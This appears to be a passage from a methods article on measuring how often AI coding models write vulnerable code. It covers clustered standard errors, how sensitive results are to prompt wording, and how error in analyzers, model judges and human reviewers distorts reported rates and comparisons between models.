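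Both teams conclude that their results are stable, which is true for the tasks they used. Peng and colleagues found 68.8% of programs vulnerable, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 to 2.9 points. If they had used 148 new tasks in each run, it would have been about √(0.688 × 0.312/148), or 3.8 points. Subtracting the observed variance (1.4² to 2.9²) from 3.8² leaves a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points that comes from the choice of tasks and would not shrink with more runs of the same tasks.

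In the same data, the task appears to matter more than the model. All five models had the same outcome on 65.5% of the tasks, and the best and worst models were less than nine points apart.

### The clustered standard error

The ordinary formula for the standard error ignores the likeness between programs from the same task. The correction follows from counting pairs of programs.

Suppose that a study has *k* tasks with *m* programs each, so *N* = *km* programs in total. Score each program 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. Let σ² be the variance of one score, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an overall rate *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two programs from the same task. The number of vulnerable programs in a task is the sum of *m* scores. Its variance contains σ² once for each program and *r*σ² once for each ordered pair of programs, of which there are *m*(*m*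 − 1):

variance for one task = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the tasks are independent of each other, the variance of the total is *k* times as large. Dividing by *N*² converts the total into a share:

variance of the share = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in round brackets is the ordinary formula, and 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* is the design effect. When *r* = 0, the design effect is 1 and the ordinary formula applies unchanged. When *r* = 1, every program from a task gets the same verdict and the design effect is *m*, so the study has only *k* independent observations however many programs it generates.

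Researchers don't need to estimate *r* to use the correction. For each task *i*, they can take the number of vulnerable programs *vᵢ* and subtract the number they would expect at the overall rate, *p* times the number of programs *nᵢ*. The clustered standard error is

SE = √(Σ(*vᵢ* − *p nᵢ*)²) / *N*

Social scientists developed clustered standard errors, and Miller recommends them for tests of language models. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

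### The Copilot experiment with clustering

In the main Copilot experiment, 44.0% of 1,084 programs were vulnerable. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±3.0 points.

The published counts for the 54 tasks are a poor fit for the assumption that programs are independent. In one task about memory allocation in C, all 24 programs were vulnerable, 13.4 more than the 10.6 expected at the overall rate. In a task about reading an entry from a list of vehicles, 11 of 24 were vulnerable, an excess of 0.4. The squares of all 54 differences add up to 1,879. Dividing the square root of that sum, 43.4, by the 1,084 programs gives a clustered standard error of 4.0 percentage points, or a margin of ±7.8. The 95% interval is then about 36% to 52%, instead of 41% to 47%.

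The variance is about 7.0 times what it would be if the programs were independent, so the 1,084 programs carry about as much information as 154 independent ones. Programs from the same task have a correlation of about 0.31, and each task had 20 programs on average, so the formula for the design effect gives 1 + 19 × 0.31 = 6.9. This is slightly below 7.0 because some tasks had more programs than others.

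Accounting for clustering can change a study's conclusion as well as its margin of error. If all the programs were independent, the p-value for the 12-point gap between Copilot's C and Python programs would be below 0.0001. Accounting for clustering by task gives a standard error of 7.9 points and a p-value of about 0.13.

Other conclusions hold up when the analysis accounts for clustering. Mahmud and colleagues found run-time errors in 9.3% of their AI-written programs and 2.6% of human solutions to the same tasks. In a test that ignored clustering, the gap was 9.3 standard errors. Their main analysis groups programs by task and also adjusts for how many functional tests each program passed. In that analysis, the odds of an error (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were 2.15 times as high for AI code, with a 95% interval from 1.52 to 3.03. This result is about 4.4 standard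 errors from no difference, which is much weaker evidence than 9.3 but still strong.

The 54 Copilot tasks are not fully independent either, because the researchers wrote three for each weakness. All three null-pointer tasks had rates of 79% or more. Clustering by the 18 weaknesses raises the margin to ±9.5 points. Anthropic, the AI company where Miller works, recommends clustering on "the unit of randomization", which depends on what the researchers sampled. That unit is the weakness if the claim also covers weaknesses beyond these 18.

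With only 18 clusters, the usual error bars are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A common small-sample correction widens the margin to ±10.5 points for 18 weaknesses and ±8.1 for 54 tasks.

### More tasks or more samples

The variance of a rate has one part that only new tasks can reduce and another that extra samples can reduce too:

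variance of the share = (variance between tasks)/*k* + (variance within tasks)/(*km*)

In the Copilot data the variance between tasks is about 0.078 and the variance within tasks about 0.170. With these values the formula predicts the margin for other designs:

| Tasks | Programs per task | Programs in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | 54 | ±13.3 points |
| 54 | 5 | 270 | ±8.9 |
| 54 | 20 | 1,080 | ±7.8 |
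| 54 | 100 | 5,400 | ±7.5 |
| 108 | 10 | 1,080 | ±5.8 |
| 216 | 5 | 1,080 | ±4.5 |
| 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | ±3.0 |

Going from 20 to 100 programs per task would have required 4,320 more programs and narrowed the margin by 0.3 points. Doubling the number of tasks and halving the samples per task would have narrowed it by two points with no extra programs. The new tasks would have to differ substantially from the old ones, because a near copy of an old task behaves much like another sample from it.

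Tasks cost more than samples, because somebody has to write each one and work out how to check it. For a fixed budget, the best number of programs per task is about

√[(cost of a task / cost of a program) × (1 − *r*)/*r*]

With *r* = 0.31, a team should generate about 10 programs per task if adding a task takes the same resources as generating and checking 50 programs. If adding a task takes only the resources needed for five programs, three per task is enough. The second case is closer to tests of coding agents, because an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single attempt, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

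Extra samples per task help more when two models are compared on the same tasks. Much of the variation between tasks then cancels out, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that randomness in generation usually accounts for most of the variation that remains.

### When the tasks are a fixed list

A serious objection to this analysis is that nobody drew the 54 Copilot tasks at random. The researchers took 28 from CodeQL's documentation and 9 from MITRE's examples, and invented the other 17. No larger collection exists from which another 54 could be drawn, so it is unclear what uncertainty the clustered standard error measures.

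Miller imagines that the questions were drawn from an infinite, unseen population. This is a useful fiction if other researchers with the same aim would have written similar tasks. The clustered standard error then estimates how much their results would differ. It doesn't account for a bias that all the tasks share, as when researchers tend to choose flaws that are easy to trigger. The Copilot tasks came from three sources, so comparing them gives a rough check. The share of vulnerable programs was 41% on tasks from CodeQL's documentation, 44% on MITRE's and 48% on the researchers' own. With so few tasks from each source, chance could easily explain these differences.

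The alternative is to treat the tasks as fixed and count only chance in generation. The margin for the Copilot experiment then falls to ±2.4 points, which is even smaller than the ordinary formula gives. The margin depends on what would change if someone repeated the study:

| What would be new in a repeat | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Programs only | ±2.4 points |
| Programs, and tasks for the same 18 weaknesses | ±6.8 |
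| Programs and tasks, ignoring how they group into weaknesses | ±7.8 |
| Programs, tasks and weaknesses | ±9.5 |

(The ±2.4 is approximate. Copilot offered only suggestions that differed from each other, so a program that it would have written ten times counts once.)

The smallest margin of error is enough for claims about only the tasks on the list. For example, a company may want to know whether an update made its coding assistant worse on the 54 tasks it checks before each release. A reviewer may want to know whether a published percentage can be reproduced with the same tasks and model. A buyer may have written a list of tasks into a contract. Wang compares such cases to a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those questions.

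A margin of error that leaves out the choice of tasks is too small for a claim that doesn't name the task list. "Copilot writes vulnerable code 44% of the time when a mistake is possible" is such a claim, and so is "model A is more secure than model B", because both extend to tasks that nobody has written yet. Wang argues that most tests exist to measure an underlying ability, so their error has to include the choice of questions. Security tests often have the same purpose, and a study that reports the smaller margin should name its task list in the same sentence as the result.

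### How much the wording matters

Pearce and colleagues made 16 variations of one SQL injection task, and only the two that added another database function had an obvious effect. The others were small changes, such as tabs instead of spaces, a reworded comment or a different database library. The original prompt led to 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. Naming a well-known Python developer as the file's author led to 4 out of 25, naming the study's own lead author to 11 out of 24, and adding spelling mistakes to 13 out of 23.

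Chance could have produced this whole pattern, although the paper offers a few explanations for it. If the original and the 14 small variations all had the same true rate, differences at least as large as these would occur about 18% of the time (χ² = 18.7 with 14 degrees of freedom). The difference for spelling mistakes looks significant on its own, with a p-value of about 0.02, but it is the largest of 14 differences from the original. The experiment also doesn't show that small changes are harmless, because with 25 programs, the margin of error for a single wording is about ±19 percentage points.

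Sternfeld and colleagues looked for such effects on a much larger scale. They changed prompts one token at a time, making 18 variants for each token by altering one letter, altering three letters or substituting a similar token. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, so each task had about 2,000 variants or more. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a request to unpack an archive led the model DeepSeek-Coder to omit the check that keeps files inside the destination folder. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 changes had any effect.

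Such flips are expected at temperature 0 because the model always takes the more probable option. When a safe and an unsafe option are almost equally probable, a stray letter can change which one it takes. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, with ten programs for each prompt and a correction for the number of tests. A similar share of tasks still had variants that significantly changed the results, so the changes to the prompts must shift the probabilities themselves, not merely break ties. Agreement between repeats at temperature 0 can be falsely reassuring, because a model can return the same verdict three times for one prompt and the opposite verdict for the same prompt with a typing error.

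### The 2026 study of prompt syntax

Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, removed grammatical parts from prompts. They started with 150 descriptions of programs and used a parser to delete one phrase or clause at a time, which gave 4,320 variants for each of three programming languages. Three open models wrote a program for every prompt, and CodeQL checked the results. These are the shares of Python programs with at least one flaw:

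| Model | Original prompts | Variants with a part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 61 of 150 (40.7%) | 1,964 of 4,320 (45.5%) |
| Phi-4 | 57 of 150 (38.0%) | 1,951 of 4,320 (45.2%) |
| Athene-V2 72B | 56 of 150 (37.3%) | 1,689 of 4,320 (39.1%) |

The paper's text states that the Python variants were less vulnerable than the originals, but its table shows the reverse. The table doesn't prove that the deletions did harm, because its two columns weight the tasks differently. Each description counts once among the originals, but a long description has more parts to delete and so counts more often among the variants. If long descriptions lead to more flaws, the variants will appear more vulnerable even if no deletion has any effect.

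The same problem affects the main finding, that Python code is more often vulnerable when the deletion comes later in the prompt. For Qwen, the vulnerable share was 57% after deletions in the second sentence and 100% after deletions in the sixth. Only prompts with at least six sentences can lose part of a sixth sentence, so the later groups contain a different set of tasks. These groups are also very small. Athene's rate of 86.36% at the sixth sentence fits 19 of 22 variants, and its rate of 87.50% at the eighth fits 7 of 8. An average description produced 29 variants, so each of these groups may come from only a few descriptions. The significance tests nevertheless treat all variants as independent, and some of the p-values are below one in a billion.

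Cicalese and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three programs per prompt and found the same trends. Random variation between samples is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the repetition did not change the mix of tasks. A better test would compare each variant with its original prompt and cluster the differences by original prompt. Some deletions also change the request. Removing "valid" or an "only if" clause can remove a security requirement, so part of any effect would come from the change in content rather than syntax.

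### What clustering covers

If researchers word each task separately, differences in wording are part of the differences between tasks, so clustering standard errors by task accounts for both. Clustering can't account for a choice that applies to every task, such as the instructions that introduce each prompt. For example, Jiang and colleagues ran the same Claude model under two agent names on 10 tasks, with 8 attempts at each. On their measure of how reliably an agent produces working code, the model scored 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. They attribute the gap to the name, the only difference between the two setups. Ten tasks are too few to show how widely this applies, but an effect like this would shift the results of a whole study, and the study's standard error would not reflect it.

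*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that rephrasing a prompt, changing the temperature or switching the model used as a judge can reverse a ranking. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for these choices, so as a study grows, they narrow around a value that depends on the choices and miss the true value more often.

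A team can vary the wording of its instructions without generating more programs. If it planned 20 samples for each of 54 problems, it could write five versions of the instructions and generate four samples per problem with each. The programs would still belong to 54 clusters, one for each problem, but the average would no longer depend on a single set of instructions. Comparing the results for the five versions would also give a rough idea of how much another version might change the average.

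## Errors made by analyzers, model judges and human reviewers

Testing more tasks and samples narrows the margin of error around the percentage of vulnerable programs, but it doesn't correct for a detector that misses flaws or flags secure code. In two recent studies, CodeQL missed 66% and 90% of the programs that human reviewers had judged vulnerable.

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of vulnerable programs that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of secure programs that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. A study that relies on an analyzer alone cannot calculate any of these. It can report only the flag rate, the share of all programs that the analyzer flags, and readers usually take that as the rate of vulnerable code.

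### How an analyzer reaches a verdict

The simplest rules match a pattern in the code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes how three common analyzers work. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs checks on it. Semgrep compares the code with templates that look like code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can also trace data from one function to another.

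A typical pattern rule flags every call to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The call is dangerous if the text comes from an untrusted source, but the rule raises a false alarm when the programmer wrote the text. The rule also misses equally dangerous code written in a form that its author did not anticipate.

Data-flow analysis is meant to distinguish the two calls by tracing the text to its origin. In a tutorial on CodeQL, the software company Tweag (2025) calls the statements where untrusted data originates "sources" and the statements that consume it "sinks". For SQL injection, the source might be a web form and the sink a database command. The analyzer reports a flaw if it finds a path from a source to a sink with no step that makes the data safe.

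Taint analysis traces untrusted data from where it enters a program (a source) to where it could do harm (a sink). If a programmer wrote a custom cleaning function that the analyzer doesn't recognise, the analyzer reports a safe path as a flaw. If the analyzer's lists lack a source or sink, or the data passes through a library it can't follow, it misses a real path. It also misses flaws that involve no such path, such as a missing check of who may delete a record.

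*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives examples of a false positive and a false negative from CodeQL, both in C. One program writes a random number between 0 and 1, with two decimals, into a 100-character buffer. CodeQL flagged a possible overflow, although the text is at most four characters long. Another program allocates memory and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded, and CodeQL missed the error.

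The verdict can also depend on which rules a team switches on, so two teams that both report using CodeQL could reach opposite verdicts on the same program. GitHub, which maintains CodeQL, groups the rules into suites and rates the precision of each rule. Two of the rules detect server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker choose where a server sends its requests. GitHub's *Full server-side request forgery* rule has a "high" precision rating and belongs to the standard suite. Its *Partial server-side request forgery* rule, for cases where the attacker controls only part of the address, has a "medium" rating and appears only in two larger suites.

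### Five versions of a URL check

Suppose a website redirects visitors to an address given in a link, but should send them only to example.com. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization* documents a CodeQL rule for finding faulty checks of that address. The first two rows of the table come from that documentation, and the other three are hypothetical. The last column shows the verdict of a rule that looks only for a web address written out inside the check.

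| What the program checks | Is it secure? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The link contains "example.com" | No, evil-example.net/example.com passes | Flagged |
| The link ends with "example.com" | No, benign-looking-prefix-example.com passes | Flagged |
| The link contains the text stored in the variable `domain` | No, for the same reason as the first | Missed |
| The link ends with the text stored in `domain` | No, for the same reason as the second | Missed |
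| "example.com" is in a list whose only item is the link's exact host name | Yes | Flagged |

The rule wrongly flags the last version because Python uses `in` both to check whether a string contains some text and to check whether a list contains an item. The rule flags three of the five versions, and two of those three are insecure. Four versions are insecure in total, so its sensitivity is 50%.

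The wording of a task can determine which version a model writes. If the task names example.com, the model may write that address directly into the code. If the task asks for a function that takes the permitted domain as an input, the model will probably use the variable. The same rule would therefore look good on the first task and useless on the second.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, describe a subtle flaw in code by OpenAI's GPT-4o that neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged. The program tried to restrict redirects to example.com but could still accept an address such as https://example.com@evil.com. A browser treats everything between the slashes and the @ as a user name and goes to evil.com.

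### How a correct total can hide wrong verdicts

That program was one of 1,080 that Firouzi and Ghafari took from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o had written 10 Python programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code. Each task targeted one weakness from MITRE's Top 25. One trained reviewer labelled whether each of the 1,080 programs contained the target weakness, a second labelled one program per task, and a faculty expert settled any remaining disagreements.

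The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep gave 60% and CodeQL 80%. Anyone who compared only these totals would conclude that Semgrep is nearly perfect. But the published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened to each group of programs:

| Reviewers' label | Flagged by Semgrep | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 225 | 196 | 421 |
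| Secure | 207 | 452 | 659 |
| Total | 432 | 648 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed 196 vulnerable programs and flagged 207 secure ones. Although 403 of its verdicts were wrong, its count of vulnerable programs was only 11 too high, because the two kinds of error happened to nearly cancel out in this set of programs. If a tenth of the programs had been vulnerable, Semgrep with the same sensitivity and specificity would have flagged about a third of all programs.

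The paper states that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels. Its table implies about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so CodeQL probably matched the labels more often than Semgrep. Neither figure is impressive, because a detector that called every program secure would have matched 61%. CodeQL flagged only 34% of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep flagged 54%.

These numbers may somewhat understate the analyzers' accuracy. The reviewers looked only for the target weakness, but both tools often reported other weaknesses too. If those reports counted as flags, some apparent false alarms could be real flaws of another kind. The misses are harder to explain this way.

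### When scanners disagree

Using several analyzers at least shows how much a result depends on the choice of analyzer. Dai, Xu and Tao ran CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer on the same Python programs in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), later published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026). For one model's answers to 1,140 general programming tasks, CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Bearer's most frequent finding, with 200 occurrences, was the use of a weak cryptographic algorithm.

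The analyzers could also disagree about whether a change had helped, so a study's conclusion could depend on which one it used. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make the resulting code more secure. With GPT-4o on the general tasks, the share of programs rated secure rose from 64.0% to 68.6% according to Bearer, fell from 74.8% to 74.5% according to Bandit, and stayed at 99.0% according to CodeQL.

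To find out which detectors were right, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs by hand. These came from a different model and a set of security tasks. The researchers also tested two language models as judges. The paper's text mentions 44 programs, but the rows of its table add up to 42:

| Detector | Flagged, of 21 vulnerable | Flagged, of 21 secure | Correct verdicts, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
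| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (model judge) | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (model judge) | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The best detector gave 24 correct verdicts, while a coin toss would average 21. The detectors' errors differed widely. CodeQL labeled nearly every program secure, and the Llama judge labeled every program vulnerable. The sample is small, but chance alone can't explain a gap between 2 and 21 flagged programs out of 21. The Qwen judge reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its log, although the program had no log.

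### Sensitivity depends on the tasks

Lunghi and colleagues compared analyzers with security tests, which run a program and check whether it resists misuse. They wanted to use the analyzers' alerts to guide models during code generation, so they first measured how many insecure programs set off an alert. Three open models wrote Python programs at temperature 0 for the 140 tasks in the SecEvalPlus benchmark. The researchers kept the programs that passed the functional tests, counted those that failed any security test as insecure, and ran Semgrep and Bandit on them.

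| Model | Working programs | Failed a security test | Of those, flagged by an analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 89 (87%) | 5 (5.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 227 (81%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 215 (62%) | 9 (4.2%) |

The last two models answered each task three times, so their programs are not independent. The analyzers flagged 26 of 531 insecure programs. A study that relied on the analyzers would have reported that about 4 to 6% of the working programs were vulnerable, instead of 62 to 87%.

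This result depends on the tests being fair, since a test that requires protection the task never called for would make a sound program look like a missed vulnerability. Lunghi and colleagues also chose SecEvalPlus partly because its solutions rarely set off alerts. Many of its weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match. The study did not include CodeQL, which was too slow to run after every line of code.

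Their second benchmark, RiskyPy, is the opposite case. It includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. The analyzers flagged 80 to 94% of the working programs that a model judge considered insecure, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. For DeepSeek, 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs, so an alert barely raised the probability that a program was insecure.

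On the third benchmark, BaxBench, models write server applications and the researchers attack them. Semgrep flagged 32% of DeepSeek's exploitable applications. Its most frequent alert there was a false alarm, because it flags the setting that lets the server accept connections from outside its container, which the task requires.

The sensitivity of the same two free tools therefore ranged from about 4% to 94%. Accuracy measured on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another, so a study can't validate its detector by citing somebody else's figure.

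### Two experts, one model judge

RiskyPy has no security tests, which is why Lunghi and colleagues used a model judge, GPT-5.1. Its instructions were to call a program secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. To validate the judge, two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience independently labelled the same 50 programs by the same definition. They agreed on 33. The published totals are enough to reconstruct all their verdicts:

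| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Agreement on 66% of the programs sounds better than it is, because two people who label at random also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

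The first expert called 60% of the programs secure and the second 34%. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "secure" for 0.60 × 0.34 = 20.4% of programs and both would say "not secure" for 0.40 × 0.66 = 26.4%, so chance agreement is 46.8%. The experts actually agreed on 66% of programs, which gives κ = (0.66 − 0.468)/(1 − 0.468) = 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.36 is "fair", though the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary.

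Kappa also shows little agreement between the analyzers and the reviewers in the 1,080-program study. The reconstructed counts give about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.26 for CodeQL. But kappa depends on how common the flaw is. If two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 programs and agree on 92, their kappa is only 0.16, because they would agree on about 90 by chance. A study should therefore publish the full table of verdicts as well as kappa.

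GPT-5.1 agreed with the first expert on 37 of the 50 programs (κ = 0.46) and with the second on 36 (κ = 0.47). Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. That is true in this sample, but paired tests of the differences give p-values of about 0.4 and 0.6, so chance could easily explain them.

They also point out that the judge matched one expert on 9 of the 17 disputed programs and the other on 8, and conclude that its labels fall within the range of human disagreement. A coin toss would also have passed this check, because with only two possible labels, every verdict on a disputed program matches one expert or the other. The better evidence is that the judge gave the same label as the experts on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed. The judge is clearly more selective than the two that Dai and colleagues tested,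 which flagged almost everything.

### What "ground truth" means when experts differ

Researchers measure a detector against a set of labels called the ground truth. In the RiskyPy check, one expert judged 40% of the 50 programs vulnerable, while the other judged 66% of the same programs vulnerable. This 26-point gap is larger than the difference between most models.

If the second expert's labels are treated as the truth, the first expert has a sensitivity of 55% (18 of 33) and a precision of 90%. If the first expert's labels are treated as the truth, the second has a sensitivity of 90% but a precision of only 55%, because half the secure programs get a false alarm. Each expert would look like a mediocre analyzer by the other's standard. They differed mostly in strictness, since the second expert called the program insecure in 15 of the 17 disputes.

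Reviewers can disagree about whether code is vulnerable, as an example from Dai and colleagues shows. A model was asked to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the user. It did, and CodeQL found no flaw. Dai and colleagues count this as a missed command injection because the code doesn't check the script for malicious commands. Another reviewer could reply that the task was to run the script, and that the danger depends on who can supply one, which the code doesn't show.

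Reviewers agree more when the question is narrower. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, the reviewers had to decide only whether one named weakness was present, and their kappa was 0.94. The paper gives this figure after describing how the reviewers discussed disagreements, so it may include agreement reached through discussion. The narrow question does not cover other flaws in the program, and two reviewers from the same group may overlook the same things.

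Researchers can measure the uncertainty caused by disagreement between reviewers, although averaging won't remove it. At least two people should label the same programs before discussing them, and the study should report its main result under each person's labels. If one model beats another under both the stricter and the more lenient labels, the disagreement doesn't change their ranking.

Reviewers also have to look at programs that the detector did not flag. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers from 2025 on secure code generation. Five included some manual inspection, and in one of these the researchers reviewed Bandit and CodeQL warnings and discarded the false ones. Such a review raises precision but can't find missed flaws, so the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the original. In the Semgrep table above, removing all 207 false alarms would lower the measured rate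 from 40% to 21%, when the true rate was 39%.

### Meta's CyberSecEval

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark from Meta, published the accuracy of its Insecure Code Detector, which contained 189 pattern rules. The benchmark covered eight programming languages and 50 CWE entries. The researchers labelled 50 programs per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Seven models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests on average.

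Those accuracy figures are high partly because of how the team built the tests. The team ran the detector on open-source code, and wherever it found a flaw, they gave the model either the ten preceding lines or a description of the flawed code. They then used the same detector to judge what the model wrote, so every test started from a kind of flaw that the detector could recognise. The 79% is the detector's recall on code written for these tests, and is weak evidence of its recall on other code. The figures for single languages are also imprecise. If 30% of the labelled programs were insecure, each language had about 15 insecure examples, so its recall has a margin of error of around 20 points.

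The design also weakens the paper's best-known finding, that models better at coding write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues measured quality by how closely a model's text resembled the original code, which they had selected because it contained a flaw. A model that reproduced the original would score well on quality and badly on security, whether or not it was better at coding.

Other researchers objected that nobody could run CyberSecEval's code. Dai and colleagues left the benchmark out of their study because its reference solutions were fragments of functions, which made it hard to write tests for them. *SECODEPLT*, a later benchmark, criticises rule-based detection as less precise than dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs. It supplies test cases and working attacks instead. *AutoSUIT Bench*, by Osebe, Yang and colleagues, also cites the high error rate of pattern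 matching with tools such as CodeQL as a reason for a new benchmark.

Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench as part of CyberSecEval 4, which Meta describes as building on the suite's three earlier versions. AutoPatchBench tests whether AI can repair 136 vulnerabilities in real C and C++ code. Fuzzing exposed each of them by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something broke.

### What analyzers remain good for

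Analyzers are cheap and fast, and with fixed rules they produce the same results on the same code every time. Each finding includes the line and the rule, so a person can check it quickly. Analyzers are therefore worth running before each software release. For example, a company that wants to keep a weak algorithm out of its code needs only a rule that reliably matches that algorithm.

An analyzer measures security best when researchers know which flaw to expect and have checked the rule that detects it. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for particular tasks. Researchers had inspected the rules for an earlier benchmark, and the CodeQL team had fixed two errors the researchers reported. The new study compared CodeQL with manual inspection on 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. The verdicts matched on 37,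 with one false alarm and two misses.

The study's reported recall of 90.5% from this check is probably too high. Flagged programs made up half of the sample, but CodeQL typically flagged about 30% of programs in the main experiments. Misses occur among unflagged programs, so a sample with too few unflagged programs also has too few misses. If 30% of programs are flagged, 5% of those flags are wrong and 10% of unflagged programs are vulnerable, the recall is 0.285/(0.285 + 0.070), or about 80%. The 10% comes from 2 programs out of 20, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 97%. That is still better than most of the results for unchecked rules.

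Combining analyzers can help if the researchers choose the combination to suit the purpose. The figures from Firouzi and Ghafari show the trade-off (the last row is calculated from the others):

| A program counts as vulnerable if | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep flags it | 54% | 52% |
| Both flag it | 30% | 76% |
| Either flags it | 58% | 51% |

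A reviewer with little time could start with the programs that both tools flag, since three in four of them have the target weakness. To miss as few vulnerable programs as possible, researchers could count a flag from either tool, but they would still miss 42% of those programs, and half of the flags would be wrong.

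## How detector errors distort a comparison

An analyzer's errors distort comparisons between models as well as the percentages it reports, even when the same tool checks every model's code. If its error rates are the same for every model, the errors shrink the measured difference between two models. If its error rates vary from model to model, they can hide the difference or reverse it.

### From the true rate to the flag rate

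Let *p* be the true share of vulnerable programs, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The detector flags a share Se of the vulnerable programs and a share 1 − Sp of the secure ones, which is its false-alarm rate. The flag rate *q* is therefore

*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × *p*

and solving for *p* gives

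*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The last formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works for any detector with a yes-or-no verdict, including a language model used as a judge.

On 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled by hand, Semgrep had a sensitivity of about 53% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. With those error rates, Semgrep would flag 31% of programs from a model that never wrote vulnerable code and 53% from a model that always did, so the flagged rates of any two models would differ by at most 22 points. Semgrep would overstate true vulnerability rates below about 40% and understate higher ones.

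The correction removes this bias but adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that also allows for chance error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Without their small-sample adjustment, the standard error is

SE = √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

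where *N* is the number of programs in the new study, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of secure and vulnerable programs in the hand-labelled set. Suppose Semgrep flags 400 of 1,000 new programs. The flag rate has a 95% margin of ±3 points. The corrected rate is 39%, with a margin of ±19 points, even though it uses 1,080 hand labels. Dividing by 0.22 multiplies every chance error by about 4.5.

### Equal errors shrink a difference

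If the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, subtracting one flag rate from the other removes the constant term:

*q*(A) − *q*(B) = (Se + Sp − 1) × (*p*(A) − *p*(B))

The factor Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags secure and vulnerable programs equally often. On the 1,080 programs, it was 0.22 for Semgrep and about 0.23 for CodeQL. If 40% of model A's programs and 30% of model B's are vulnerable, Semgrep would flag 40.2% of A's and 38.0% of B's, reducing the 10-point difference to 2.2 points.

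A smaller difference needs a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, a study needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*q*(A)(1 − *q*(A)) + *q*(B)(1 − *q*(B))] / (*q*(A) − *q*(B))²

independent programs from each model. For true rates of 40% and 30%, the requirements are:

| Detector | Flag rates | Programs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% and 30% | 350 |
| CodeQL, with the error rates above | 20% and 18% | 4,500 |
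| Semgrep, with the error rates above | 40% and 38% | 7,700 |

A comparison using CodeQL needs fewer programs than one using Semgrep because a flag rate near 20% varies less by chance than one near 40%. A study with several samples per task would need more programs than either figure.

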